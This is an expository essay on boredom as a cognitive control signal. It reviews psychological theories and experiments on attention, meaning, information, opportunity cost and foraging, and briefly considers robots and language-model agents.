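# Boredom as a cognitive control signal and what it implies for artificial agents

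## What is boredom, and what is a control signal?

Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting to engage the mind and failing to. Psychologists were slow to study it. Bench and Lench (2013), in *On the Function of Boredom*, found only 12 articles reporting experiments on its effects, compared with 510 on the effects of happiness, sadness, anxiety and anger. The field has grown considerably since then, and several theories in psychology and neuroscience now describe boredom as a signal that arises when a person could put time and attention to better use elsewhere, and that pushes the person to do so. Such a signal might be useful to any agent with limited time and more than one thing to do, including artificial agents. Danckert and Elpidorou (2023), in *In search of boredom*, argue that defining boredom by its function, without reference to any particular bodily state, can extend the definition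 to animals and even machines.

### An afternoon of proofreading

Suppose an office worker has to check two thousand names against the forms people filled in. For half an hour the work is tolerable. Then she notices that she has gone down a whole column without taking in a single name. She goes back, looks at the clock, and thinks about the letter she would rather be writing. She is able to do the job and she is not tired. *Same Same but Different* (Wolff, Radtke and Martarelli, 2022) uses its own reference list as a similar example of a task that a person may have the skill and energy for and still find boring.

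Her condition is state boredom, a passing episode. The usual definition comes from *The Unengaged Mind*, a 2012 paper by the psychologist John Eastwood and colleagues, which describes boredom as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". A bored person must both want such activity and be unable to engage in it, so someone content to stare out of a train window with an empty head is not bored.

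What counts as engagement is less settled. Danckert, Mugon and colleagues (2018), in *Boredom*, separate engagement from effort, so a person who drifts into a fantasy about winning the lottery is engaged, even if unintentionally. Danckert and Elpidorou (2023) say engagement also requires a willingness to make an effort and intentional actions aimed at getting meaning or information from something. The proofreader who slips into a daydream has therefore escaped boredom on the first account, but perhaps not on the second. Her case also shows why measuring how boring a task is differs from measuring how bored a person is. Wolff and colleagues point out that someone may rate a film as very dull but have spent it happily planning the evening.

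Several other conditions can look like boredom. A bored proofreader badly wants something to hold her attention, while an apathetic one would not care whether the list or anything else did. Fatigue centres on effort and depletion and usually makes people want to rest (Gurrieri, Gambini and colleagues, 2026, *Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders*), whereas bored people want something to do. Frustration requires a definite goal and an obstacle to it, so the proofreader would be frustrated if her computer kept crashing ten names from the end. Curiosity draws a person towards particular information, while boredom drives a person away from whatever they are doing. Seiler and Dan (2024), in *Boredom and curiosity*, compare curiosity to appetite and boredom to hunger.

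Experiments can separate these conditions. Wolff and colleagues cite a study in which making a game harder raised players' frustration and lowered their boredom. The conditions can also intensify one another. In *The state of boredom*, van Hooft and van Hooff (2018) had 443 psychology students rate their boredom and frustration separately after more than two hours of compulsory tests. The two ratings were more strongly correlated among students who felt they had little say in how to do the tasks. A second study, which experimentally varied both boredom and freedom in 120 people, found the same result for frustration. Still, the boundaries are less firm than the definitions suggest. Gurrieri and colleagues warn that boredom overlaps substantially with apathy and depression, and that the evidence for treating them as separate comes mostly from questionnaires that people filled in once.

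Boredom proneness is a lasting tendency to be bored often and in many situations. People who score high on it do not reliably get bored faster when given a dull task in an experiment; Wolff and colleagues report only a moderate correlation between the two. One reason is that the standard questionnaire, which includes items about sitting around with nothing to do, may measure how badly people cope with boredom as well as how easily they get bored. Danckert and colleagues similarly suggest that people who claim never to be bored probably do get bored, but respond so quickly and so well that they hardly notice. A finding about boredom proneness, such as its link with gambling, is therefore weak evidence about what a single episode of boredom does.

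### What makes something a control signal

Cognitive control is the set of processes that direct attention and effort towards a chosen task and away from others. A proofreader relies on it because a practised reader sees "Jonhson" and takes in "Johnson", a habit she has to suppress for two thousand lines. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, illustrate it with the Stroop task, in which people see the word "green" printed in red and have to name the colour of the print. Without an instruction, they read the word. Falk, Ochsner and Bassett (2025), in *Neural dynamics of cognitive control*, describe control more broadly, as helping people pursue goals when they face resistance or are uncertain what to do. This description suits boredom better. *Why does the mind wander?* (2019) lists task switching, attention, inhibition and the monitoring of progress among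 the processes that researchers call cognitive control, and cautions that nobody has defined the system's boundaries very precisely.

Shenhav and colleagues divide control into three jobs. Monitoring gathers information about how things are going, specification decides which task to pursue and how hard, and regulation carries out the decision by adjusting lower-level processes such as perception. They call the instruction that specification produces a "control signal". It has an identity (checking the spelling, say, rather than reading for sense) and an intensity. Boredom looks much more like the information that monitoring gathers, which in their examples includes diminishing payoffs from the current task, and it does not fit their narrow meaning of "control signal". They also distinguish information about how hard to work, such as an error, which is a reason to concentrate more, from information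 about which task to do, such as a falling payoff, which is a reason to consider doing something else.

In a wider sense, which covers both the order and the information behind it, a control signal is any internal quantity that changes how an agent allocates attention, effort or time, whether or not the agent feels it. A thermostat, for comparison, tracks the gap between the room's temperature and the set temperature, turns the boiler on, and stops when the gap closes. Anyone who claims that boredom is a control signal needs to explain what it tracks, what it changes, and when it switches off.

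Theorists disagree most about what boredom tracks. In Danckert and Elpidorou's proposal, which most resembles a thermostat, an agent monitors its mental engagement and becomes bored when the level falls outside its desired range. The same list can therefore bore one proofreader and suit another who wants less engagement. Bench and Lench propose that boredom tracks the fading of emotion, arguing that persisting with a goal brings less benefit once the pleasure or annoyance it produced has worn off. Wolff and colleagues suggest that boredom tracks surprise, and sets in when outcomes no longer turn out better or worse than the person predicted.

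Researchers agree more about what boredom does. Attention leaves the task, and the person starts looking for something else. Unlike hunger or thirst, boredom does not specify what to look for. Danckert and colleagues hold that the signal indicates only a need for change and does not assess the current activity in any obvious way. This would help explain why bored people turn to such different things, some of them harmful. Boredom alone also does not determine whether a person stops a task, since people who are bored by their tax returns still finish them.

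Van Hooft and van Hooff describe boredom as tied to an activity, so that it ends when the person gives the activity up. Danckert and Elpidorou's account implies that giving up the activity isn't always enough. If the proofreader pushes the list aside and does nothing, the gap between how engaged she wants to be and how engaged she is stays as wide as before, so she should still be bored. She could also close the gap while still working on the list, for instance by racing the clock.

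These claims are harder to test because the signal does not seem to have a bodily measure. Danckert and colleagues describe an experiment in which a film of two men hanging up laundry raised viewers' heart rates and lowered the electrical conductance of their skin, compared with a sad film. A later experiment also found lower conductance, but heart rate was lowest when people were bored, perhaps because the other conditions were pain and surprise. People reading a dull text about soil reported growing more restless and more sleepy at the same time. Danckert and Elpidorou conclude that no level of arousal defines boredom. A functional definition appeals to them because episodes of boredom share a role in directing behaviour.

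### Function, feeling and preference

The word "boredom" can refer to the signal's function, to the unpleasant feeling, or to a lasting preference for variety. The three mostly occur together in everyday life, so there is little need to separate them, but we do need to separate them when discussing animals and machines.

Danckert and colleagues use pain to explain the difference between function and feeling. A person who hits a thumb with a hammer feels pain, but the function of the pain is to make the person drop the hammer and tend to the thumb. Wolff and colleagues go further and suggest that boredom can affect behavior before a person feels it. For example, an academic might finish a paragraph and open a social media feed without knowing why, and feel the familiar craving for something to want only when such small escapes fail. This is more a proposal than a finding. Their supporting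 data come from 40 people who watched randomly moving dots with a timer in the corner of the screen. Those who reported more boredom looked at the timer somewhat more (a correlation of about 0.32), but because participants were reporting their boredom every minute, the result cannot show that boredom affects behavior unnoticed.

Animals can't report how they feel, so researchers have to infer boredom from what they do. In *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, Meagher and Mason (2012) kept 16 mink in plain cages and 13 in cages with running water, shelves and changing objects to play with. After about seven months, they presented the mink with ten stimuli, some unpleasant (a puff of air), some attractive (a moving toothbrush to chase) and some with no obvious meaning to a mink (a scented candle). They reasoned that apathy should reduce interest in everything, an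 inability to feel pleasure should reduce interest in rewards, and boredom should raise interest in everything, including unpleasant things. The mink from the plain cages approached all kinds of stimuli faster and ate more treats. This is good evidence against apathy and fits the function of boredom well, but it is weaker evidence that the mink felt bored. Seiler and Dan add that tests of this sort measure a general search for information, which curiosity could drive as well as boredom.

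A preference for variety is different from boredom. Psychologists study a strong form of this preference as sensation seeking, a lasting taste for novel and intense experiences together with a readiness to take risks for them. Wolff and colleagues find a modest and inconsistent link between sensation seeking and how easily people get bored, and trace much of it to the usual sensation-seeking questionnaire, which includes a set of questions about boredom. Someone can order a different dish every week without having tired of last week's. The preference for variety is part of what that person likes and has no condition that switches it off, whereas boredom depends on how the present activity is going.

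Whether a machine can be bored depends on what we mean by boredom. At least some machines can be bored in the functional sense, because engineers have built the signal in. *Emotional metacontrol of attention* (2017) describes a robot with a visual search task whose program contained one feedback signal for being unable to do the task, labelled frustration, and another for lack of challenge, labelled boredom. Both changed where the robot directed its attention, and they improved its performance and helped it out of deadlocks. Neither the labels nor the better performance shows whether the robot felt anything, which is a question about machine consciousness. By Eastwood's definition, which requires an aversive experience, a robot that feels nothing has the control signal without being bored. A preference for variety depends on what the designers or the training rewarded. A program that earns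 points for every new place it visits will keep moving even if it cannot register that a task has gone stale.

### Reward, exploration and goals

In economics and computer science, reward is the quantity an agent acts to increase. In a learning program, it is a number the program receives after an action. For people, the word is used more loosely to mean whatever makes an outcome worth having. The value of an action is all the reward the agent can expect from it, including what comes later. Checking name 1,141 gives the proofreader almost no immediate reward, but it has value because somebody needs a correct list by evening.

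Exploitation means taking the option that looks best now, and exploration means trying another to learn about it. The proofreader exploits when she continues down the page with her usual method. She explores when she sorts the list by surname to see whether errors show up faster that way, which may take ten minutes and not help. An agent has to balance the two, because it can remain stuck with a poor method if it never explores and will not finish the list if it never stops exploring. Danckert and Elpidorou connect boredom with both sides of this balance, as a sign that the present activity makes too little use of the mind and as a prompt to try others.

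Her time also has an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative she gives up by proofreading. If she could have written the letter or tidied her desk, the cost is only the value of the letter, the better option, because she could not have done both in the same hour. *Inattention over time-on-task* (2025) summarises an influential theory by Robert Kurzban and colleagues that this cost tends to rise the longer a person stays with one task, and that boredom signals the rise.

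A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. The proofreader wants a correct list to keep her job, and she may want the job to support her family. The literature on boredom often uses "goal" without saying which kind it means. Bench and Lench write that boredom prompts people to abandon a goal and take up a new one, and their examples include a couple who tire of lounging about on honeymoon and go back to work. It is far from clear that the couple has given up a final goal. Van Hooft and van Hooff suggest that boredom signals a lack of progress towards goals that matter to the person. On that reading, the deeper goals don't change, and an activity seems pointless when judged against them. Whether boredom could ever lead an agent to drop a final goal bears on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level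 of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal.

Many current artificial agents are language-model agents, in which a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict how text continues, chooses actions in a loop. It reads a description of the situation, picks an action such as opening a file or running a search, receives the result, and chooses again, often with a memory of earlier steps. Such an agent could take over the proofreader's list. If it wrote at line 900 that the work was getting tedious, the remark might reflect some internal quantity that was changing how it worked. It might equally be the kind of thing people write that far into a long task, since people wrote most of the text these models learn from.

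## What makes a situation boring?

The proofreader's list could be boring because the names are too monotonous to hold her attention, because she sees no point in checking them, or because she learns nothing new from them. Psychologists have built a theory on each of these possibilities, and newer models try to combine them. Which theory is right affects what boredom could do as a control signal. If boredom tracks attention, she needs a task that is easier to concentrate on, but if it tracks meaning, she needs one that seems more worth doing.

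### Attention and meaning

In *The Unengaged Mind*, Eastwood and colleagues define boredom as an unpleasant state in which a person cannot engage her attention with the thoughts or surroundings that a satisfying activity requires, notices that she can't, and blames her surroundings for the feeling. *I'm Bored!*, the Association for Psychological Science's press release about the paper, gives the example of a patient in a doctor's waiting room. The magazines are dull, the clock seems to move slowly, and the patient wants anything to engage with.

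This theory predicts that whatever makes it hard to pay attention will also tend to cause boredom. People with impaired attention do report more boredom, but it is hard to tell which comes first. Danckert and Elpidorou describe a study that compared people's boredom ratings with their errors on a test of sustained attention. Initial boredom was unrelated to early errors. After the first block of trials, people who had made more errors were more bored, as the theory predicts. But in later blocks, people who were already more bored made more errors. Lapses of attention may therefore be both a cause and an effect of boredom.

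Wijnand van Tilburg and Eric Igou put more weight on meaning. In their view, boredom signals that an activity lacks purpose and prompts people to look for a more purposeful one. The proofreader might concentrate easily on the list and still be bored because she suspects nobody will use it. The theory predicts that bored people will be drawn to worthwhile activities, and van Tilburg and Igou found that boredom made people more willing to help others, particularly when the help seemed meaningful.

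### Westgate and Wilson's model

*Boring thoughts and bored minds* (Westgate and Wilson, 2018) combines the two ideas. In this model, attention fails when a task is too easy or too hard for the mental resources a person has available. Meaning fails when the activity doesn't serve a goal the person values, or when the person has no such goal. Either failure is enough to cause boredom. Low demands can match low resources, so a tired commuter can enjoy a very simple phone game.

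Their evidence includes ratings from 1,364 people across 14 studies, conducted online, in the laboratory and in the field. The activities ranged from simulated air-traffic control to sitting alone and trying to think enjoyable thoughts. Participants used nine-point scales to rate how bored they were, how hard they found it to concentrate, and how meaningful the activity felt. Trouble concentrating and lack of meaning predicted boredom about equally well, and people who reported both were the most bored. The two were not closely related, and the effect of one did not depend on the level of the other.

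Ratings like these don't establish the direction of cause, since a person may judge a task pointless because it bores her. Westgate and Wilson therefore also varied the possible causes experimentally. To vary meaning, they offered or withheld charitable donations for the same mundane task, and people were more bored when the task felt less meaningful.

To study attention, the experimenters used a ten-minute air-traffic simulation of ambiguous difficulty, which some people found too easy and others too hard. Boredom was highest at both extremes and lowest near "just right", while frustration rose steadily with perceived difficulty. The results were similar when the experimenters varied the difficulty themselves. The harder game that Wolff and colleagues mention made players less bored but more frustrated, perhaps because it moved them from "too easy" towards "just right".

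The experiments are good evidence that deficits in attention and meaning each contribute to boredom, but weaker evidence that either deficit is enough by itself. Raising someone's boredom rating by a point or two may not take them from interested to bored.

The model also predicts that the cause of boredom affects what people do about it. People with too little challenge have mental resources to spare, so they should look for something interesting, even if it is unpleasant, while people who are overwhelmed should prefer something easy and enjoyable. In the doctoral thesis *Why Boredom is Interesting*, Westgate (2018) found that different types of boredom did lead to different preferences between interesting and enjoyable activities. This is hard to reconcile with the view that boredom indicates only a need for change. However, the signal may be the same each time, and people may choose a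 remedy using other cues, such as how tired they feel.

### Information, and the difference from curiosity

The sociologist Orin Klapp argued in 1986 that people become bored when information is either too repetitive or too noisy. Danckert and Gopal (2024), in *Boredom as information processing*, apply his theory to individual psychology, and Seiler and Dan offer a version based on Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of information. Shannon's measure, entropy, is the average surprise of the symbols in a message. If each symbol *i* occurs with probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy is

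*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Seiler and Dan link boredom to the information a person receives, which depends on both the entropy of the source and the person's ability to decode it. A message that repeats one letter 20 times has an entropy of zero and is boring because there is almost nothing in it to decode. A message of 20 different letters has an entropy of log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits per letter. The static on an untuned television also has high entropy, but it is boring because the viewer can't learn anything from it, so low entropy alone doesn't explain boredom.

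Danckert and Gopal describe an experiment by Geana and colleagues that comes close to a direct test of the information theory. People had to guess numbers. In one condition the numbers were completely random, and in another the experimenters showed each number in advance. In a third, the numbers clustered around an average, so people could learn the pattern and improve their guesses. People were least bored in the third condition. This result fits the theory well, although learning may also have made it easier to pay attention.

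Seiler and Dan suggest that attention, a sense of control and perceived meaning may all affect the "ability to decode". This breadth lets their theory cover many causes of boredom, but it also makes the theory harder to test unless someone can measure decoding separately. Klapp kept meaning separate from repetition, so he could distinguish family meals and religious rituals, which are repetitive but meaningful, from routines that are merely tedious.

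Seiler and Dan use the same framework to compare boredom with curiosity. Both lead people to seek information, but they differ in most other respects:

| | Boredom | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | Unpleasant | Pleasant |
| Attention | Low and drifting | High and focused |
| Sense of time | Time drags | Time passes quickly |
| Arousal | Mixed | High |
| Trigger | Too little usable information in the present situation | A specific gap in what the person knows |
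| What the person seeks | Almost any source of information | The missing piece |
| Expected effect on knowledge | Broad, with many gaps | Detailed, but on few topics |

Seiler and Dan argue that nobody can be bored and curious at the same time, because boredom feels bad and curiosity feels good. A patient who flicks through a magazine out of boredom and then stops at an intriguing headline has probably moved from boredom to curiosity. A person can still be prone to both, and questionnaire studies have found correlations between the two tendencies ranging from about −0.3 to +0.5.

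Curiosity also depends much more than boredom on what a person already knows. It is strongest at intermediate uncertainty, when people have some idea of the answer but aren't sure, and it can grow as they get closer to finding out.

The effects on knowledge in the last row of the table are predictions. To support them, Seiler and Dan cite a study of people browsing an online encyclopedia. Some people jumped between unrelated articles, and others moved among closely connected ones. Seiler and Dan attribute the first style to boredom and the second to curiosity, but browsing patterns alone can't establish that. Researchers would also need to ask people how bored or curious they were while browsing.

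### An optimal level of engagement

Danckert and Elpidorou argue that inattention, lack of meaning, lack of novelty and high opportunity cost can all cause boredom by moving a person away from her desired level of engagement. An agent that can be bored therefore needs a desired level of engagement, a way of monitoring its current level, and a way of comparing the two. The desired level depends on what the person is trying to do. A climber who chooses a route beyond her ability because she wants to stretch herself is still engaged at the level she wants, but she won't be if the route turns out to be much easier or harder than she wanted.

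Trudel, Risko and colleagues (2025), in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*, develop the idea by analogy with homeostasis, the process by which the body keeps its temperature and other conditions within a safe range. Their "set point" is also a range. Monotony or chaos can push a person outside it, and boredom, like effort and anxiety, is a signal that this has happened. The person then looks for a way to become engaged again, and the boredom ends when she finds one. Doing so may make her worse at the task. If the proofreader lets her mind wander, she may feel more engaged but miss more spelling mistakes.

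The desired range of engagement can change with experience, which limits the analogy with body temperature. Trudel and colleagues call this kind of regulation allostasis, or stability through change. It also allows people to act before they are bored. For example, a proofreader who remembers how dull last year's list was might bring a radio this time.

Trudel and colleagues think a fault in this learning process could explain boredom proneness. A person who repeatedly fails to find anything engaging may come to expect a level of engagement that few activities can provide, or to accept only a very narrow range of activities. Ordinary pastimes then disappoint her, and she concludes that they don't help. She becomes less likely to give the next one a fair chance, so her expectations stay unrealistic and the boredom continues. The fault could also lie elsewhere in the loop, for instance if she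 misjudges how engaged she is.

The evidence for this explanation is fairly thin. Trudel and colleagues cite a correlation between boredom proneness and sensation seeking, which could mean that boredom-prone people need unusually high stimulation. But the usual sensation-seeking questionnaire includes questions about boredom, which may account for some of the correlation. Gurrieri and colleagues report that boredom-prone people tend to feel boredom more intensely in particular situations. A faulty loop would explain that, but so would general difficulty paying attention. Studies that followed people's expectations over several years could help distinguish the two explanations.

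### A vigil, an impossible task and a hobby

Some boring work is important. Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1975), in *Physiological, subjective, and performance correlates of reported boredom and monotony*, had 45 men watch a simulated air-traffic radar display for an hour and respond as quickly as possible to infrequent changes in the letters and numbers on it. In a real control room, lives could depend on noticing such a change. If boredom came only from a lack of meaning, a controller who understood this would rarely be bored. A defender of the meaning theory could reply that the job is meaningful but a minute of looking at an unchanging screen is not. The defender would then need to specify the length of time over which people judge meaning.

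Danckert and Elpidorou argue against the attention theory using the similar case of military drone operators, who report being bored even though they are at least partly attending to their screens. This is a good objection to the claim that bored people aren't paying attention, but a weaker one to the claim that they find it hard to keep paying attention, which seems true of most long monitoring tasks. Westgate and Wilson's model easily explains the case, because the work can be meaningful and still demand too little.

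Tasks that are too difficult can be boring, which is hard to explain if boredom is simply a lack of stimulation. In *Perceptions of Control Influence Feelings of Boredom* (Struk, Scholer and Danckert, 2021), participants played rock, paper, scissors against a computer that either always won or always lost. Boredom was highest among those who felt they had very little control and those who felt they had a great deal. The attention, information and optimal-engagement theories are all consistent with this result.

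It is hard to explain why a person facing an impossible task should be bored as well as frustrated or anxious. Westgate and Wilson suggest that people are bored when they lack the mental resources to pay attention, and frustrated when this keeps them from an outcome they want. Trudel and colleagues allow for several signals at the upper limit of engagement but leave open how these interact. They also discuss a formal model that separates the signals more sharply. In it, boredom leads to exploration only when information is redundant, while rising effort leads people to return to what they already know.

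Repetitive hobbies can be pleasant, which is a problem for the view that boredom comes from a lack of new information. Someone who spends her evenings knitting plain scarves gets little novelty or new information, yet she may not be bored. A defender of this view could point to small variations in the wool or to the satisfaction of seeing the scarf grow, but the satisfaction seems to have more to do with meaning than with information. Westgate and Wilson would probably say that an easy task suits a tired person and serves her goal of relaxing. On Danckert and Elpidorou's account, she isn't bored because she wants only a little engagement and gets it, and the same scarf might bore her on a morning when she wanted a challenge. This is plausible, but the explanation is circular if the only evidence that she wanted little engagement is that she wasn't bored.

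### Measuring engagement without asking about boredom

To avoid the circularity, researchers would need to measure both the engagement a person wants and the engagement she has, without relying on how bored she is. Trudel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to determine the right measures and their upper and lower limits. They suggest combining task errors, self-reports, and physical measures such as heart rate, skin conductance and pupil size.

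None of these is a good measure by itself. People can perform well without paying attention, as when an experienced knitter works without errors while thinking about something else. *A systematic review and multilevel meta analysis* found that studies have linked boredom with high and low physical arousal about equally often, so arousal is no better a guide. Brain scans of bored people show more activity in the default mode network, a set of regions involved in mind-wandering and thinking about oneself. Trudel and colleagues caution that this activity may reflect people dwelling on their boredom, which would make it a poor measure of disengagement.

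Giving the proofreader a second task might work better. She could press a key whenever she heard a tone, and slow responses would suggest that the list was taking up much of her attention. This would measure only her current engagement, and not whether she was engaged willingly. Researchers would have to establish her desired level before she started, either by asking her or by changing what she expected. Danckert and Elpidorou propose the second approach, setting people's expectations before giving them tasks that vary in repetitiveness. If the gap between desired and actual engagement then predicted boredom better than either measure did alone, the theory would have passed a serious test. Danckert and Gopal acknowledge that nobody has yet directly tested whether people strive for optimal engagement, so for now the theory is better at explaining why someone was bored than at predicting who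 will be.

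## What do opportunity costs have to do with mental effort and boredom?

Opportunity cost is easier to change in an experiment than a person's desired level of engagement, because the experimenter can offer a better alternative without changing the task. The idea that boredom tracks opportunity cost grew out of a debate about mental effort, including why a task like checking a list of names feels like hard work.

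### Effort as a supply that runs out

For about two decades, most research on self-control started from the theory that it draws on a limited supply of energy. The psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed in 1998 that using self-control on one task leaves less for the next, a state they called ego depletion. Experimenters usually tested the theory by giving two groups different first tasks and then the same second task. One group might first copy out a text while omitting every letter *e*, which means suppressing a habit, while a control group copied the whole text. The theory predicted that the first group would do worse on the second task.

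Many of the more than 600 studies of ego depletion found this effect. However, Wolff and Martarelli point out in *Bored into depletion?* that large, pre-registered replication studies failed to find it, and that there are signs of publication bias, in which positive results get published more often than negative ones.

The supply itself was also hard to identify. Supporters suggested glucose, the brain's main fuel, but the brain's total consumption rises only slightly during demanding mental work. In some experiments, people did better after rinsing their mouths with a sugary drink, which gives the brain almost no extra fuel. Incentives can also offset the effect, even though they don't replenish the supply. Wolff and Martarelli add that people often report increasing effort during a long task while their performance stays level or improves.

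This doesn't prove that mental capacity never declines. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* treats energy, missed opportunities and limits on processing as separate costs that may all contribute to performance. It adds a fourth, the gradual weakening of the processing units that effort relies on. But a few minutes of copying text are poor evidence for such a decline.

### Effort as a price

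Kurzban and colleagues (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, explain mental effort without assuming that it depletes a resource. They start from the fact that some mental processes, especially those behind cognitive control, can serve only a few tasks at once. The proofreader can sit upright and breathe while she checks names, but she can't compose a letter at the same time, because both tasks require her to hold words in mind. Using these processes to check names therefore has an opportunity cost.

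Kurzban and colleagues propose that the mind continually estimates the costs and benefits of the current task, and that people feel the result as effort. This feeling motivates them to shift some of their mental processes away from the task, so their performance falls.

Suppose checking names is worth 5 units a minute to the proofreader, the letter 3, and planning dinner 1. The opportunity cost of checking names is 3, the value of the letter, so it makes sense for her to continue. An hour later, checking names is worth 4, but the letter is now urgent and worth 6. Checking names should now feel like more of a strain, although the names are no harder than before.

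In this theory, boredom signals that the same opportunity cost is rising over time. *Inattention over time-on-task* therefore predicts that people become more bored, perform worse and turn to other things more readily the longer they stay with a task. But if effort and boredom both track the same cost, it is unclear why they feel different. *Too hard, too easy, or just right?* (Embrey, Mason and Newell, 2024) describes a later reinforcement-learning model in which effort signals that rest is worth more than carrying on, while boredom signals that another activity may be worth more.

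The depletion and opportunity-cost theories make different predictions. If mental effort uses up a limited resource, how a task feels and how well a person does it should depend on how much work they have already done. If the feeling of effort instead reflects the value of what else the person could be doing, changing the alternatives should change both, even when the task and the work already done are the same.

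### How much effort is worth making

Kurzban and colleagues explain why effort has a price, but a person also has to decide how much of it to make. The expected-value-of-control theory of Shenhav and colleagues gives a formula for this, in which "signal" has their narrow meaning of an instruction with an identity and an intensity:

*EVC*(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

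The sum is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is if the person applies that much control in the current situation. An outcome's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the best expected value of control available afterwards, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A low γ gives later rewards little weight. The last term is the cost of control, which rises with intensity. In this theory, the mind compares the possible signals and chooses the one with the highest total.

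Suppose the proofreader could check a name with three levels of concentration. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity they leave out later rewards:

| Concentration | Chance of catching an error | Cost | Net value if a catch is worth 10 | Net value if a catch is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Medium | 80% | 3 | **5** | 13 |
| High | 95% | 5 | 4.5 | **14** |

At a value of 10, she should concentrate moderately, because the additional errors she would catch by trying harder aren't worth the extra effort. Doubling the value makes high concentration worthwhile. A somewhat harder list may also justify more concentration, but if the errors are so well hidden that concentrating doesn't help her find them, she should make very little effort.

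Shenhav and colleagues argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the frontal lobes, makes this calculation. Activity there rises with the reward on offer and the difficulty of the task. People normally handle a confusing item faster if the previous one was confusing too, presumably because they are already concentrating harder. This adjustment disappeared in a group of patients after surgery on the region. These findings suggest that the region helps set the intensity of control, but they don't show that it calculates anything like the formula.

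The two theories define the cost of effort differently. Kurzban and colleagues define it as the value of the missed alternative, so effort should cost little when nothing else is worth doing. Shenhav and colleagues assume that control has a cost of its own, and account for alternatives by comparing the expected values of different tasks. In their theory, if the list becomes less rewarding, the proofreader could either try less hard or switch to the letter. Their formula has no separate term for boredom.

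### When to leave

Animals looking for food face a similar decision about when to switch. In his doctoral thesis, *The Desire to Act*, Struk (2019) says that no field has benefited more from the idea of opportunity cost than the study of foraging. The field's best-known result is the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976.

A bird eating berries from a bush finds fewer the longer it stays, but it eats nothing while flying to the next bush. According to the theorem, it should leave when the rate at which it is finding berries falls to the average rate it could achieve over the long run, counting the time spent flying. If *G*(*t*) is the total gain after time *t* at a bush, and *T* is the travel time, the long-run rate is *G*(*t*) / (*t* + *T*). This is highest when

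*G*′(*t*) = *G*(*t*) / (*t* + *T*)

where *G*′(*t*) is the current rate of gain.

The same reasoning applies to tasks. Suppose successive hours on a task yield 8, 4, 2 and 1 units, switching tasks takes 2 hours, and the next task will be just like this one. Leaving after one hour gives 8 units in 3 hours, or about 2.7 per hour. Leaving after two gives 12 units in 4 hours, or 3 per hour. Leaving after three gives 2.8 per hour and after four gives 2.5, so the best time to leave is after the second hour. The third hour would still yield 2 units, but that is less than the average of 3 per hour the person can get by moving on.

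The best time to leave a task depends on how long it takes to switch to another, as well as on the task itself. If switching took 6 hours, it would be best to stay for the third hour, but if it took half an hour, it would be best to leave after the first. Switching to a phone takes a few seconds, which may be one reason it is hard to stay with a slow task when a phone is within reach.

A boredom signal that followed the theorem would start when the present task began to yield less than the person could expect elsewhere. The same task could then be boring in a rich environment and tolerable in a poor one. But the theorem doesn't easily explain the proofreader's boredom, because she checks about as many names in the fourth hour as in the first. If her yield stays constant and her other tasks are no better, she should never leave. A defender of the theory would have to show that something else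 changes, for instance that she stops learning anything from the list or that the letter becomes more urgent.

### Choosing between effort and doing nothing

Embrey and colleagues tested how the available alternatives affect whether people choose effort or boredom. They gave psychology students three tasks. In Add-1, the students saw four digits, one per second, and had to add 1 to each, so 3719 became 4820. In Add-3, which is harder, they had to add 3 to each digit. In the third, they did nothing for ten seconds. Each student made 60 choices, 20 for each pair of tasks, and knew that no choice would end the experiment sooner.

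Some students took part online, while others handed over their phones and sat alone in a laboratory room containing only a computer. The researchers excluded those who admitted doing something else during the experiment or who got fewer than a quarter of the answers right on either adding task, which left 49 online and 51 in the laboratory.

The harder task became more attractive when the alternative was duller, whereas people who simply avoided effort would always prefer to do nothing. The odds of choosing Add-3 were about twice as high online, and 1.3 times as high in the laboratory, when the alternative was doing nothing rather than Add-1. An earlier study by Wu and colleagues had found a stronger effect, with people preferring the hard task to doing nothing but indifferent between the easy task and doing nothing. Embrey and colleagues didn't find this odd pattern, perhaps because each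 of their students had tried all three tasks. The students chose Add-1 over doing nothing more often than they chose Add-3 over doing nothing.

Students were also more likely to choose the harder option in the laboratory than online, with odds 2.55 times as high across all the pairs. When the choice was between Add-3 and doing nothing, students online tended to do nothing, while those in the laboratory tended to do the sums. Embrey and colleagues suggest that for students at home, doing nothing meant being free to do anything else. But they didn't assign students to the two locations at random, and the presence of an experimenter may have encouraged those in the laboratory to choose the harder task.

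Embrey and colleagues warn against treating these results as a success for the opportunity-cost theory. Almost any theory of choice predicts that what people choose depends on what else is on offer. Kurzban and colleagues make a more distinctive prediction, that the alternatives affect how hard people work on a task once they are doing it. Yet accuracy on Add-1 and Add-3 hardly changed with the alternative, and was almost the same in both locations. The alternatives affected some of the ratings, but only in the laboratory, where students found Add-1 less boring when the other option was doing nothing than when it was Add-3.

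The accuracy result is evidence against the theory, though perhaps weak evidence. Once students had chosen a task, the other option was unavailable until their next choice a few seconds later, so it had little time to distract them. A long task with a tempting alternative in view throughout would be a better test.

### A room full of forbidden things

Struk's thesis comes closer to such a test, though it measured boredom rather than performance. In the first experiment, 161 students spent ten minutes in a room that was almost empty for some and, for others, also contained a laptop, a half-built Lego car, an unfinished jigsaw, paper, crayons and chalk. Struk told the students in the almost empty room, and about half of the others, to stay seated and entertain themselves with their thoughts. The rest were free to use the objects. If boredom tracks opportunity cost, the students who had to ignore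 the objects should be the most bored.

The result was inconclusive, largely because many students disobeyed. Of the 60 who were supposed to ignore the objects, 23 broke the rules, as did 15 of the 57 in the empty room, some of whom got up to explore the desk drawers or do squats. Among those who obeyed, median boredom on a nine-point scale was 5 with the forbidden objects, 3 in the empty room, and 2 for those who could use the objects. But the difference between the forbidden-objects and empty-room groups was not quite statistically significant, and it disappeared when Struk included the students who broke the rules.

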